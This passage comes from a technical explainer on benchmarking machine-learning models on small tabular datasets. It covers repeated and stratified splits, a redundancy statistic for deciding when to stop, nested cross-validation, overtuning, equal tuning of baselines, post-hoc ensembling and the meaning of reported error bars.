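Measuring how much precision repeated splitting adds requires the true error of every trained predictor, which a small dataset cannot supply. The experiments therefore used very large datasets and divided each into three parts. The first part, the study set, served as the small dataset and was split repeatedly. The second, much larger, gave each predictor's true error almost exactly. The third supplied increasingly large test sets for a single predictor, to find the size at which one split became as precise as K splits. The experiments repeated this with many independent study sets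 and compared the variances across them.

The main simulation used a regression task with five features, 1,000 training examples per split, 250 test examples and 1,000 independent repetitions. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. ExtraTrees is a forest whose trees split at random thresholds. The MLP had one hidden layer of 32 units. "Random features" is a ridge regression on 50 random nonlinear transformations of the inputs, redrawn at every fit.

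| Model | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the formula | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| MLP | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The formula predicts the gain almost perfectly for ridge regression and ExtraTrees, but after 200 splits it underestimates the gain for the other two by a factor of two to three. It assumes that all the predictors make the same mistakes, which is false for unstable models. Suppose a patient is in the test set of ten splits. Logistic regression fits nearly the same weights each time and gets this patient right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so the nine extra tests add no information. An MLP may get the patient right in six splits and wrong in four. The average of 0.6 is a much better estimate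 of how the algorithm does on this patient than a single 1 or 0.

The gain compares each algorithm only with its own single-split score, so a gain of 15 for random features doesn't mean that their score is more precise than ridge regression's. The gain also leaves out training instability, because the researchers subtract each predictor's true error before computing the variance. Repeated splits average out some of that instability too.

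Gains were similar on real data. On PatchCamelyon, a set of image patches of lymph-node tissue labelled for cancer, using 20 splits was equivalent to having a test set 7.6 to 11.1 times larger for four networks trained on 400 images. On Yelp reviews, with 1,000 training examples, the gains for three language models ranged from 6.1 to 11.1 times. These figures are less certain because each is based on 50 repetitions. The interval for the largest PatchCamelyon gain runs from 7.9 to 16.7, and the researchers found that their estimates tend to be a little high at this number of repetitions.

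Repeated splitting helped less when training data were extremely scarce. With five or ten training examples, 20 splits in the simulation were equivalent to only 2.2 to 4.0 times as much test data. Searching for hyperparameters inside each training set increased the gain for the MLP, from 6.8 to 14.2 with a grid search, because different splits led to different settings and so to more varied predictors.

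### Why new seeds on one split are no substitute

If averaging over an MLP's instability helps this much, retraining it on one split with different seeds might give the same benefit. Eve and colleagues tried both repeated splits and repeated seeds, with 20 fits each, on 100 simulated training examples.

| Model | Gain from 20 seeds on one split | Gain from 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
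| ExtraTrees | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| MLP | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Random features | 2.3 | 9.3 |

They explain this by dividing the evaluation noise on a given split into two parts. One part is the same for every fit because it comes from which patients are in the test set. The other part changes with the seed because different fits get different patients wrong, and retraining averages out only this part. Ridge regression gives the same fit with every seed, so 20 fits are no more informative than one. For the MLP, about 55% of the noise changed with the seed, and the other 45% remained however often they retrained it. The gain from new seeds can therefore never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

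This agrees with the result in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that many runs with new starting weights are at most about as informative as two complete runs, though the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

### Which model comes out ahead

Most benchmarks rank models, so Eve and colleagues also checked how often repeated splits put two models in the right order. On PatchCamelyon with 400 training images, the true accuracy of the network WideResNet101 was 3.6 and 3.9 points lower than that of two other networks. With a single split, WideResNet101 ranked below them in 72% and 78% of the 50 repetitions, and with 20 splits it ranked below both every time. The other two networks differed by only 0.3 points, and their order was right 46% of the time with a single split and 70% with 20.

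Two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, were trained on 3,000 Yelp reviews to predict a rating from one to five stars. BERT's mean accuracy was 0.6 points higher, but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, usually by a small margin. XLM-RoBERTa's mean was lower because some of its training runs failed badly.

A single split rarely includes a failed run, so it tends to show which model wins most often. Averaging over many splits includes the failures, so the result is closer to the mean. With one split, BERT came out ahead in 24% of repetitions, and a larger test set didn't help. With 20 splits it came out ahead in 56%, a significant improvement but only slightly better than chance.

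The benchmark quantity R_n(F) is a mean over training samples and seeds, so BERT is the better algorithm by that measure. But a team that used validation data to detect failed runs and restarted them might prefer XLM-RoBERTa. The restart rule would then be part of the learning algorithm, and a fair benchmark would apply it in every split. Whether to allow restarts is also a question for the failed GAT runs on the Amazon products.

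Repeated splits help much less with significance tests. In the two WideResNet101 comparisons above, 20 splits gave the right order every time, but a standard test corrected for the reuse of patients detected the difference in only 10% of repetitions. Adding splits doesn't help much, because the correction has a minimum set by the ratio of test to training patients.

### Deciding when to stop

Since some models gain much more than others, it would help to know early whether further splits are worth their cost. Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called the *redundancy*, ω, which a researcher can compute after three random splits. For each pair of splits, the researcher takes the patients who were in both test sets and correlates the errors that the two predictors made on them. The redundancy is the average correlation times the test share t, and the expected gain is

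$$G_K\approx\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}$$

If the predictors make identical mistakes, the correlation is 1, ω equals t, and the gain is the one that the variance formula predicts. Suppose the errors on the hospital's table have a correlation of 0.9 for logistic regression and 0.3 for an MLP. With t = 0.2, ω is 0.18 and 0.06, and for 20 splits

$$G_{20}\approx\frac{20}{1+19\times0.18}\approx4.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{20}\approx\frac{20}{1+19\times0.06}\approx9.3$$

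With 200 splits, the gains would be 5.4 for logistic regression and 15.5 for the MLP. The 180 fits beyond the first 20 would lower the standard error of an 80% accuracy only from 2.4 to 2.2 points for logistic regression, so the hospital could stop at 20 splits or earlier for that model. For the MLP, they would lower it from 1.7 to 1.3 points.

The researchers tested the rule in a preregistered simulation of 243 combinations of model and data. High redundancy after three splits was a reliable reason to stop, since none of the runs in the highest third reached a gain of 10 at 20 splits. Low redundancy was a weaker reason to continue, since only 34% of the runs in the lowest third reached a gain of 7. Across 36 combinations of network, training size and score on PatchCamelyon, the formula's predictions were typically within a few percent of the measured gain, but some were far off.

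On a table as small as the hospital's, the statistic is noisy. Two test sets of 60 share only about 12 patients, so three splits give three correlations, each based on about a dozen patients. Five splits give ten correlations and reduce the noise by about a third. The formula also tends to overestimate the gain when there are few training examples. It applies only to random splits, since the test folds within one pass of k-fold cross-validation share no patients. It also needs a score that is an average over patients, such as accuracy, so it doesn't work for AUC.

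### How many folds

The number of folds determines how many patients each model trains on, and repeating the splits doesn't change that. On the hospital's table, each model trains on 200 patients in three-fold cross-validation, 240 in five-fold and 270 in ten-fold. The number of folds therefore affects the comparison if one model needs more data than the other.

Take the two invented models from the discussion of size limits, with error rates of 0.20 + 4/n for the less flexible model A and 0.16 + 20/n for the more flexible model B. Model B is worse by 16/n − 0.04:

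| Folds | Training patients | Test patients per fold | B's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 240 | 60 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 270 | 30 | 1.9 points |
| (whole table) | 300 | none | 1.3 points |

Three-fold cross-validation would train each model on only 200 of the 300 patients, which would make the flexible model look three times as far behind as it would be if trained on all 300. Repeating the procedure a hundred times would only estimate this exaggerated gap more precisely. On real data, rankings can even reverse as the training set grows. On PatchCamelyon, DenseNet121 was 2.6 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images, but 0.9 points less accurate with 240.

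More folds therefore suit a researcher who wants to know how the models would do on the whole table, but they take more computation, since one pass of ten-fold cross-validation requires ten fits instead of three. Three-fold cross-validation directly measures how the models compare with 200 training patients, and a researcher who uses it for that purpose should report the training size with the result.

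### Stratified, grouped and time-ordered splits

*Stratified* splits keep the share of each class the same in every fold. Suppose 30 of the 300 patients had the disease. A random test fold of 60 would contain six of them on average, but often four or eight. A model that predicts "healthy" for everyone would score 93% on a fold with four and 87% on a fold with eight.

Eve and colleagues measured the effect of stratification on PatchCamelyon, whose two classes are equally common. It made no detectable difference for three networks that had learned the task. A fourth, a transformer called ViT-B/16, often learned little and gave nearly the same prediction for every image. For this network, stratification halved the variance of a single split's accuracy and cut the variance of scores based on predicted probabilities by a factor of 35 to 48. Because stratification takes almost no extra effort,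 Eve and colleagues recommend it for every classification task, together with repeated splits.

With grouped data, all rows from a group have to be on the same side of the split. *Beyond IID* does this for its grouped datasets and also stratifies the splits for classification tasks. Repeating such splits can't make up for a small number of groups, since 60 splits of data from five hospitals still cover only five hospitals.

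For tasks that involve predicting the future, BeyondArena trains on everything before a cut-off date and tests on a period after it. To get several splits, it moves the cut-off back in time, but it never trains on less than half of the data, because its researchers consider such a split too unlike the real application.

### What the large benchmarks do

Both main tabular benchmarks use three-fold cross-validation and repeat it more often on smaller datasets. For the size cutoff, *TabArena* counts all rows in a dataset, and *Beyond IID* counts only training rows.

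| Benchmark | Size | Repeats of three-fold | Outer splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | under 2,500 rows | 10 | 30 |
| TabArena | 2,500 rows or more | 3 | 9 |
| BeyondArena | under 500 training rows | 20 | 60 |
| BeyondArena | 500 to 2,500 training rows | 10 | 30 |
| BeyondArena | 2,500 to 250,000 training rows | 3 | 9 |

BeyondArena would use 60 outer splits for the hospital's table. Most of them would add little for a stable model such as logistic regression, because the standard error of an 80% accuracy would stay near the 2.3 points expected from a single test on all 300 patients. The extra splits would help more for an unstable network. But each split would leave only 200 patients for training, so the benchmark would still put models that need a lot of data at a disadvantage compared with training on the full table.

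The cost grows quickly because tuning happens again inside every outer split. For a dataset of this size, BeyondArena tries 25 configurations of each traditional model and fits each one 25 times on inner splits. With 60 outer splits, that makes

$$60\times25\times25=37{,}500$$

fits per model. Each takes little time on 200 rows, but the whole benchmark, including its much larger datasets, cost about $50,000 and 16 years of machine time.

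The "Lite" approach, which *TabArena* introduced, reduces computation by keeping only the first split of every dataset. It would make BeyondArena nine times faster. The average ranking of models stays similar because chance differences on individual datasets partly cancel out across many datasets, but the results for any single dataset are much less reliable.

BeyondArena-Core, the version that *Beyond IID* recommends, consists of a few selected splits per dataset that together rank the models much as the full set does. It is five times faster than the full benchmark, and its win rates on individual datasets are 2.3 times more stable than those of the Lite version. Its splits reproduce the rankings of models that BeyondArena has already tested, but they may work less well for a new kind of model with different strengths and failures.

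## Tuning the deep model and the baseline on equal terms

Nearly all the computation in a careful benchmark goes into tuning. BeyondArena would run 37,500 fits per model on the hospital's table, all to compare hyperparameter settings. Tuning can bias the comparison if one model gets a larger search than the other. It can also pick settings that did well on the validation patients only by luck, which happens more often on small tables.

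### How a search rewards luck

Suppose the hospital sets aside 60 test patients and tunes a deep model on the other 240. It fits 100 *configurations* (sets of hyperparameter values) on 192 of them and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the remaining 48. Suppose also that the configurations' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s = 2 points, and that any two configurations disagree on 10% of patients. As in the earlier example with ten models, each configuration's share of the noise is

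$$e=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{48}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}$$

The validation scores vary because of both real differences and noise, so their standard deviation is √(s² + e²), or 3.8 points. The expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is z = 2.51. The winner's validation score is therefore about 2.51 × 3.8 = 9.5 points above the average configuration's. Its expected true lead is much smaller:

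$$\frac{z\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}=\frac{2.51\times 4}{3.8}\approx 2.6\text{ points}$$

Five-fold cross-validation inside the 240 patients scores every configuration on all of them, which lowers the noise to 1.4 points.

| Validation method | Patients scored per configuration | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 48 | 9.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Five-fold | 240 | 6.2 points | 4.1 points |
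| Perfect knowledge | no limit | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

With 1,000 configurations and a holdout, the apparent lead would grow to 12.3 points and the true lead to 3.4. In this idealised case, a longer search still helps on average, but the validation score becomes increasingly misleading.

Tuning for too long can make a model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew 1,000 samples of 64 points from a known distribution. On each sample, they tuned a classifier step by step to lower its four-fold cross-validation error. That error kept falling throughout, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the tuning had started to fit chance features of the sample.

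They also compared two versions of this classifier on 13 public datasets. The simple version has one scaling hyperparameter for all features, while the flexible version has one for each feature and so includes the simple version as a special case. With ideal tuning, the flexible version could never do worse. But on a heart-disease table with 170 training patients and 13 features, it misclassified 22.8% of test patients, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, even though it had the lower cross-validation error. It was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets. A deep model usually has more hyperparameters than logistic regression, so it too can have the lower cross-validation error and still do worse on test data.

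### Nested cross-validation on 300 patients

Cawley and Talbot conclude that tuning is part of fitting a model, so a researcher has to repeat it from scratch for every new training sample. *Nested cross-validation* does this with an outer loop for scoring and an inner loop for tuning. On the hospital's table, with five folds in each loop and 100 configurations, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 300 patients into five outer folds of 60 and set one fold aside for testing.
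2. Divide the other 240 into five inner folds of 48. Fit each configuration five times, each time on 192 patients, and score it on the 48 left out. Average the five scores.
3. Refit the configuration with the best average on all 240 patients and score it once on the 60 test patients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other four outer folds and average the five test scores.

With K outer folds, k inner fits per configuration and C configurations, the number of fits is

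$$K\,(C\,k+1)=5\times(100\times5+1)=2{,}505$$

The same search costs more or less depending on the inner loop:

| Inner validation | Fits per configuration | Total fits per model |
|---|---|---|
| One holdout | 1 | 505 |
| Five-fold | 5 | 2,505 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | 25 | 12,505 |

Repeating the outer loop four times, to average over more test splits, multiplies each total by four.

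Running ordinary five-fold cross-validation on all 300 patients for every configuration and reporting the best score overstates accuracy, because the winning configuration is chosen partly by luck. Cawley and Talbot found that such protocols favour the methods most prone to overfitting during tuning, and that on some datasets the bias was much larger than the difference between learning algorithms. A deep model could therefore appear to beat logistic regression just because its search had more chances to produce a lucky score.

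The five outer folds may well select five different configurations, which is fine because the score measures the whole tuning procedure. To get a predictor to install, a hospital then runs the same search once more on all 300 patients.

### Overtuning and how often it happens

Test error can rise during a hyperparameter search even while validation error falls. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines a measure of this effect. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. *Overtuning* is the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point. *Relative overtuning* divides this difference by the largest improvement any leader achieved over the first configuration, which is usually the default.

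Suppose the hospital's search with 48 validation patients had three leaders:

| Trial | Validation accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 75% | 78% |
| 12 | 79% | 81% |
| 60 | 83% | 79% |

The search ends with the third leader. Its overtuning is 81 − 79 = 2 points, and the largest improvement was 81 − 78 = 3 points, so its relative overtuning is 2/3, or 0.67. If the third leader's true accuracy were 77%, its relative overtuning would be 4/3, or 1.33, and the hospital would have done better with the default settings. Schneider and colleagues call overtuning severe when relative overtuning exceeds 1.

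A reanalysis of tuning records from seven published studies found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and severe overtuning in about 10%. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leading configuration beat the first one by more than 0.001 on the test score, because the relative measure of overtuning is unstable or undefined there. Some of the excluded runs may have ended with a worse configuration than the default, so the shares don't describe all tuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their runs and had severe cases in more than 15%.

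One of these studies systematically varied the conditions, using ten binary classification datasets, three sample sizes and 500 random configurations per run. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to its 14,400 runs. The table compares each condition with a reference case, an Elastic Net (a linear model with penalties on its weights) tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single holdout. The last column concerns the gap in test score between the chosen configuration and the best one tried. This gap was about 1.1 points in the reference case.

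| Change from the reference case | Odds of any overtuning | Change in the gap to the best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | −0.5 points |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | −1.0 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | −0.6 points |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | × 0.62 | −0.7 points |
| MLP | × 3.3 | +1.2 points |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | +0.4 points |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | +0.7 points |

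Ten times as much data roughly halves the odds, and repeated five-fold validation has about the same effect as going from 500 examples to between 1,000 and 5,000. The odds rise with the number of trials but level off before the search ends.

CatBoost overtuned most often, but the MLP lost the most accuracy by picking the wrong configuration. When overtuning occurred, CatBoost also lost a far larger share of its gain from tuning than the MLP did. This may be partly because CatBoost's default settings are already good, so tuning gains little and even a small loss is a large share of that gain. Schneider and colleagues warn about this weakness of the relative measure.

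Which models overtune most also depends on the datasets. CatBoost overtuned more than the MLP in this collection, but in the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues and in TabZilla, boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks overtuned more. In another collection, CatBoost and two neural networks overtuned more than the other models. Deep models therefore don't always overtune more than boosted trees, and careful validation matters for both.

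### Repeated folds and reshuffled splits

Repeated inner folds have also helped on real small tables. For datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, BeyondArena uses five repeats of five-fold validation. *Beyond IID* compares this with a single eight-fold validation for a linear model, ExtraTrees, LightGBM and the neural network RealMLP. All four predicted better with repeated folds, and RealMLP gained the most. The ranking barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93 between the two setups.

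This improvement requires about three times as many fits per configuration, 25 instead of eight. It may not come entirely from choosing better settings, because BeyondArena averages the predictions of the models from all inner folds. Repeating the folds therefore also gives it more models to average, which would help an unstable network most.

A remedy that takes less computation is to draw a new validation split for each configuration in the search, as Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) did in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*. Researchers usually score every configuration on the same split, so that an easy validation set helps them all equally. With new splits and a 20% holdout on 240 patients, two configurations share only about ten of their 48 validation patients.

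Reshuffling can help even though it makes individual comparisons noisier. Suppose the best settings lie close together, say among networks with moderate dropout, and the fixed validation set happens to contain patients whom all these networks get wrong. They then all score badly, and the search selects a worse setting from elsewhere. With reshuffled splits, each of these networks is validated on different patients, so at least one is likely to score well. Nagler and colleagues call this hedging.

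Their theory and simulations agree that reshuffling helps when many settings are almost equally good and the noise affects distant settings differently. If the noise moves all scores up or down together, a fixed split already gives nearly the right order, and reshuffling only makes that order less reliable. Reshuffling makes almost no difference to five-fold cross-validation, which already scores every configuration on every patient.

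In their experiments on real data, a reshuffled holdout often did about as well as five-fold cross-validation. On the hospital's table, it would take about 500 fits instead of 2,500. But Schneider and colleagues found that, across all conditions in the same data, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%. With a holdout scored by AUC, reshuffling cut those odds by about 23% and reduced the gap to the best configuration by 0.6 points. A hospital with enough compute for five-fold cross-validation has little reason to reshuffle.

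For very small datasets, Cawley and Talbot suggested not choosing settings at all, for example by averaging over them or using a random forest. Pretrained tabular models are a newer option, since they usually run without tuning.

### What happened when researchers retuned TabZilla

TabZilla, the benchmark of McElfresh and colleagues, allowed at most 30 trials per model, strictly limited computing time and chose settings with a single holdout. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) retrained TabZilla's MLP and XGBoost with 100 trials on the same 36 datasets and outer splits, once with a holdout and once with five-fold cross-validation. They then ranked their versions together with the original ones. The loss in the table is *log loss*, which is large when a model gives the correct answer a low probability.

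| Tuning | MLP: average rank | MLP: log loss | XGBoost: average rank | XGBoost: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, up to 30 trials, holdout | 10.79 | 0.96 | 5.56 | 0.39 |
| 100 trials, holdout | 6.09 | 0.40 | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 trials, five-fold | 2.10 | 0.34 | 1.77 | 0.34 |

With better tuning alone, a plain MLP beat the original results of all 18 models. XGBoost also improved and stayed slightly ahead, but its lead over the MLP shrank from 5.2 ranks to 2.0 and then to 0.3. The original study had underestimated both models, the MLP much more than XGBoost.

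The step from the first row to the second produced 0.56 of the 0.62 fall in the MLP's log loss. The two steps improved its rank about equally, because many models have similar losses and a small further improvement overtakes several of them. The first step combines more trials with looser limits on time and memory, so the number of trials may not explain all of its effect. In the second step, Tschalzev and colleagues also made two changes at once, using five-fold validation to choose the settings and averaging the predictions of the five fold models.

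Choosing settings by holdout can make either model look worse than it is. This happened to the MLP on the colic dataset, where it could have matched XGBoost, and to XGBoost on the profb dataset.

McElfresh and colleagues had also asked which properties of a dataset go with the gap between the best neural network and the best tree-based model. Tschalzev and colleagues recomputed the correlations with their better-tuned models:

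| Results | Correlation with number of rows (log) | Correlation with rows per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 196 datasets | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Original, 36 datasets | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 100 trials, holdout | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 100 trials, five-fold | 0.22 | −0.02 |

The link with dataset size almost vanished once the models had 100 trials, even with a holdout, so cross-validation can't be what removed it. The correlation was in fact somewhat higher with five folds than with a holdout. With 36 datasets, the usual 95% interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.12 to 0.51, which includes the original value of 0.42. The evidence on rows per feature is clearer, since that correlation fell from 0.73 to about zero with either validation method.

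The 36 datasets were a biased sample for this question. TabZilla's developers had chosen them from the 196 because the models' results, which came from the restricted searches, differed strongly on them. This selection would tend to favour datasets on which poor tuning had produced a large gap.

Tschalzev and colleagues list five later papers that compared new methods only with TabZilla's weak published baseline results, which a new method could beat simply through better tuning. Rerunning the baselines under the same protocol as the new method would have prevented this.

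### What counts as an equal search

Models differ in how many tuning trials they need, though a fair search is commonly defined as 100 trials for each. Zabërgja, Kadra and Grabocka (2024), in *Tabular Data*, ran up to 100 trials per model on 68 classification datasets, with ten outer and nine inner folds. The tuned ResNet ranked slightly ahead of tuned CatBoost, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. When they stopped the search after 30 trials, TabZilla's limit, CatBoost was ahead of ResNet. The neural networks generally needed more trials to approach their best results.

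Giving each model the same number of trials also doesn't give them equal time. The median completion time was about half an hour for XGBoost, 1.2 hours for ResNet, 2.1 for CatBoost and 5 for the FT-Transformer. A limit in hours would have allowed XGBoost many more trials than the FT-Transformer. Neither limit accounts for the advantage a model can get from the design of its search. Zabërgja and colleagues adapted the ResNeXt network for tables and chose its search ranges themselves, and it beat CatBoost even after 30 trials.

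The clearest error is to tune only the new model. Among the 14 tuned and untuned entries in the same study, XGBoost had an average rank of 9.4 with default settings and 6.3 after tuning, while the tuned ResNet had 5.5. A paper that compared a tuned ResNet with an untuned XGBoost would report a lead of 3.8 ranks instead of 0.7.

A researcher can avoid setting a single arbitrary limit on the search by showing how each model's test error changes as the search continues. *Beyond IID* plots such curves against training time for each dataset. If the curve for logistic regression is flat after 20 trials while the network is still improving at 100, more trials can help only the network, and the comparison at 100 is too early. But a researcher who stops the search where the network's test score looks best is again using the test patients to tune the model.

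### Refitting on all the data

Once the inner loop has chosen the settings, the researcher needs a fitted model to evaluate on the outer test patients. With an inner holdout on the hospital's table, it is simplest to keep the model already fitted on 192 patients, but its training then excludes 48 labelled patients. Zabërgja and colleagues point out that TabZilla kept its models this way, without refitting. They instead refitted each chosen configuration on all the training and validation data, which would give the hospital's model 25% more patients to train on.

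Refitting is awkward for networks that use early stopping, because no validation patients remain to show when to stop training. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, solved this by holding out a random 10% of the training data for early stopping in the final fit. They ran three such fits and averaged the test scores to reduce the effect of unlucky starting weights.

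Another option is to keep the five models from the inner folds and average their predictions. Each model's left-out fold determines when its training stops, and each of the 240 patients helps train four of the models. This needs no extra fits, but each new prediction requires running all five models. Averaging also cancels some of the differences between unstable models, so it helps an MLP more than logistic regression.

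TabArena and BeyondArena average the models trained on different cross-validation folds for networks, boosted trees and other traditional methods. They give pretrained models all the training rows as input, including those used for validation. Allowing only one kind of model to use its validation rows would put the others at a disadvantage, most of all on small tables.

### Combining the configurations already tried

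A search over 100 configurations produces 100 models, and a researcher can combine several of them instead of keeping only the best one. *Post-hoc ensembling* takes a weighted average of their predictions, with weights chosen to perform well on the validation data.

Ensembling each model's configurations changed the rankings on TabArena's first leaderboard. The benchmark tried a default and 200 random configurations of each tunable model. CatBoost ranked first when each model could use only its best configuration. After ensembling, the neural network TabM came first, followed by LightGBM, RealMLP and CatBoost. The main leaderboard left out some of the pretrained models of 2025 because they couldn't run on every dataset.

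The more recent figures in *Beyond IID* show how much each model improves at each stage. The table gives the average normalised error on all 142 datasets (lower is better).

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.204 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
| TabM | 0.237 | 0.189 | 0.173 |
| RealMLP | 0.271 | 0.166 | 0.121 |
| LightGBM | 0.343 | 0.195 | 0.176 |
| XGBoost | 0.346 | 0.236 | 0.224 |
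| Random forest | 0.497 | 0.393 | 0.379 |
| Linear model | 0.713 | 0.614 | 0.571 |

CatBoost has the lowest error of these models with default settings, while RealMLP has the lowest after tuning. Ensembling the tuned models lowers RealMLP's error by a further 0.045 and CatBoost's by 0.007. The ensembled RealMLP's lead over a single tuned CatBoost model is 0.053, compared with 0.046 over an ensembled CatBoost. The ensembled RealMLP's lead over an untuned LightGBM is four times its lead over a tuned and ensembled one. These averages cover tables of all sizes, so the gains on 300 patients could be different.

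Whether to ensemble depends on what the benchmark is for. TabArena aims to show the best performance each model can reach, and argues that leaving out ensembles misrepresents it. A hospital that needs a fast or easily explained predictor may care more about the results for single tuned models. Reporting results with and without ensembling serves both purposes, provided that every model gets the same treatment.

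Ensembles still need careful validation. TabArena found that using an inner holdout instead of cross-validation made all models look much worse and favoured those that already combine many predictors internally. In an ensemble of all kinds of models, the best individual models didn't always receive the largest weights. The paper suggests this is probably because the ensembling method favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

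### Strong simple baselines

Comparing a deep model with a weak baseline is a weak test, even if the baseline is carefully tuned. Papers on graph neural networks had been reporting steady progress in classifying whole graphs, such as predicting a property of a molecule from its atoms and bonds. Errica and colleagues tested five of these networks against baselines that ignored all links between nodes. On most of the chemical datasets, the baseline counted the atoms of each type and passed the counts to a small neural network.

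The study tuned each model over 32 to 72 configurations on an inner holdout, with the same features and the same ten outer folds for all models. With three final fits per fold, a model with 72 configurations needed 10 × (72 + 3) = 750 fits per dataset, and the study ran more than 47,000 in total. It used a holdout because inner ten-fold cross-validation would have raised the 750 fits to 7,230.

| Dataset | Graphs | Baseline without links | Best of five graph networks |
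|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 600 | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| D&D | 1,178 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 69.8% | 80.0% |

None of the networks beat the baseline on the three smaller datasets, even though taking the best of five noisy averages in the last column slightly favours the networks. The baseline's leads on PROTEINS and D&D are small compared with the variation between folds, so they don't show that ignoring the links is better.

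NCI1 is also the largest dataset, so its size might have helped the networks. But Errica and colleagues found more direct evidence that the links matter there. A baseline with 10,000 hidden units and no regularisation reached only about 67% accuracy on the training data, while a graph network called GIN could fit almost all of it. On the other three datasets, either the links add little to the task or the networks of 2019 failed to use them, and the accuracies alone don't show which.

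A baseline can also be weak because it lacks useful inputs. IMDB-BINARY is a dataset of 1,000 social graphs in two classes, and the points in these graphs have no features. The baseline scored 50.7% on it, about the same as guessing. When the researchers gave every model the number of links at each point, the baseline rose to 70.8%, close to the best graph network's 71.2%. The graph networks could mostly compute the number of links already, so giving it to the baseline made the comparison fairer.

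Errica and colleagues also found that earlier papers had handled tuning inconsistently. For example, the GIN paper reported accuracy on validation data, and another paper left unclear whether its results came from validation or test data. In their own experiments, average validation accuracy was always at least as high as test accuracy, as expected when the best configuration is chosen on validation data.

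Other studies support the general lesson. *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines* (2019) found that a simple MLP and a graph network with random, untrained weights beat most earlier methods. *Strengthening structural baselines for graph classification using Local Topological Profile* (2023) set out to build stronger baselines from simple descriptions of a graph's structure, citing the neglect of fair evaluation as a reason. These results are out of date as a ranking of graph networks, but in 2025 Bechler-Speicher and colleagues were still asking for well-tuned baselines that ignore a graph's links.

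For tabular data, Tschalzev and colleagues recommend including at least one strong reference model in every study. They suggest LightGBM with 100 tuning trials, five-fold validation, an established search space and no time limit. This is a sensible minimum for benchmarks that cover many dataset sizes, but it may be too weak for a table of 300 patients. Logistic regression has few settings to overtune, and an untuned TabICLv2 had the best average rank on BeyondArena's datasets with 100 to 1,000 training rows. A new deep model for small tables therefore needs to be compared with both, as well as with tuned boosted trees.

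## Reporting variation and testing a gap on one dataset

Suppose the hospital repeats its outer three-fold cross-validation ten times. The deep model and the baseline then have 30 accuracies each, and each accuracy comes from training on 200 patients and testing on the other 100. Most papers reduce each model's scores to an average followed by "±" and another number. Papers differ in what that second number measures, and the most common choices make a small gap look more certain than it is.

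### What "±" can mean

Suppose the deep model averages 80%. A single test on 100 patients has a standard error of 4.0 points. The 30 scores vary a little less than that, by about 3.3 points, because all the test sets come from the same 300 patients. Suppose also that retraining the model with new seeds on one split changes its accuracy by about 1 point. A paper could then print any of these numbers after the "±":

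| Meaning of "±" | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over seeds, one split | 1.0 | the choice of training and test patients |
| Standard deviation over the 30 splits | 3.3 | how precise the average is |
| Standard error, dividing 3.3 by √30 | 0.6 | the overlap between splits |
| 95% interval from that standard error | 1.2 | the overlap between splits |
| 95% interval that allows for the overlap | 4.9 | differences between this hospital and others |

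A standard deviation describes how much the score varies from split to split, and it stays near 3.3 points however many splits the hospital runs. A standard error describes how far the average score is likely to be from the quantity it estimates. Plotting the standard error instead of the standard deviation makes the error bars 5.5 times shorter without changing the results.

Variation over seeds takes the least compute to measure and is the least informative. It is zero for logistic regression, so the baseline's score would look exact.

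Separate error bars are also a poor guide to the gap between two models. Because both models are tested on the same patients, the gap usually varies less than either score, so the bars can overlap even when the difference is reliable. The gap needs its own interval, calculated from the 30 differences between the models' scores, one for each split.

### Why the splits are not independent

Dividing by √30 would be right if the hospital had tested the models on 30 separate groups of patients, but it has only 300 patients, and each is in ten of the 30 test sets.

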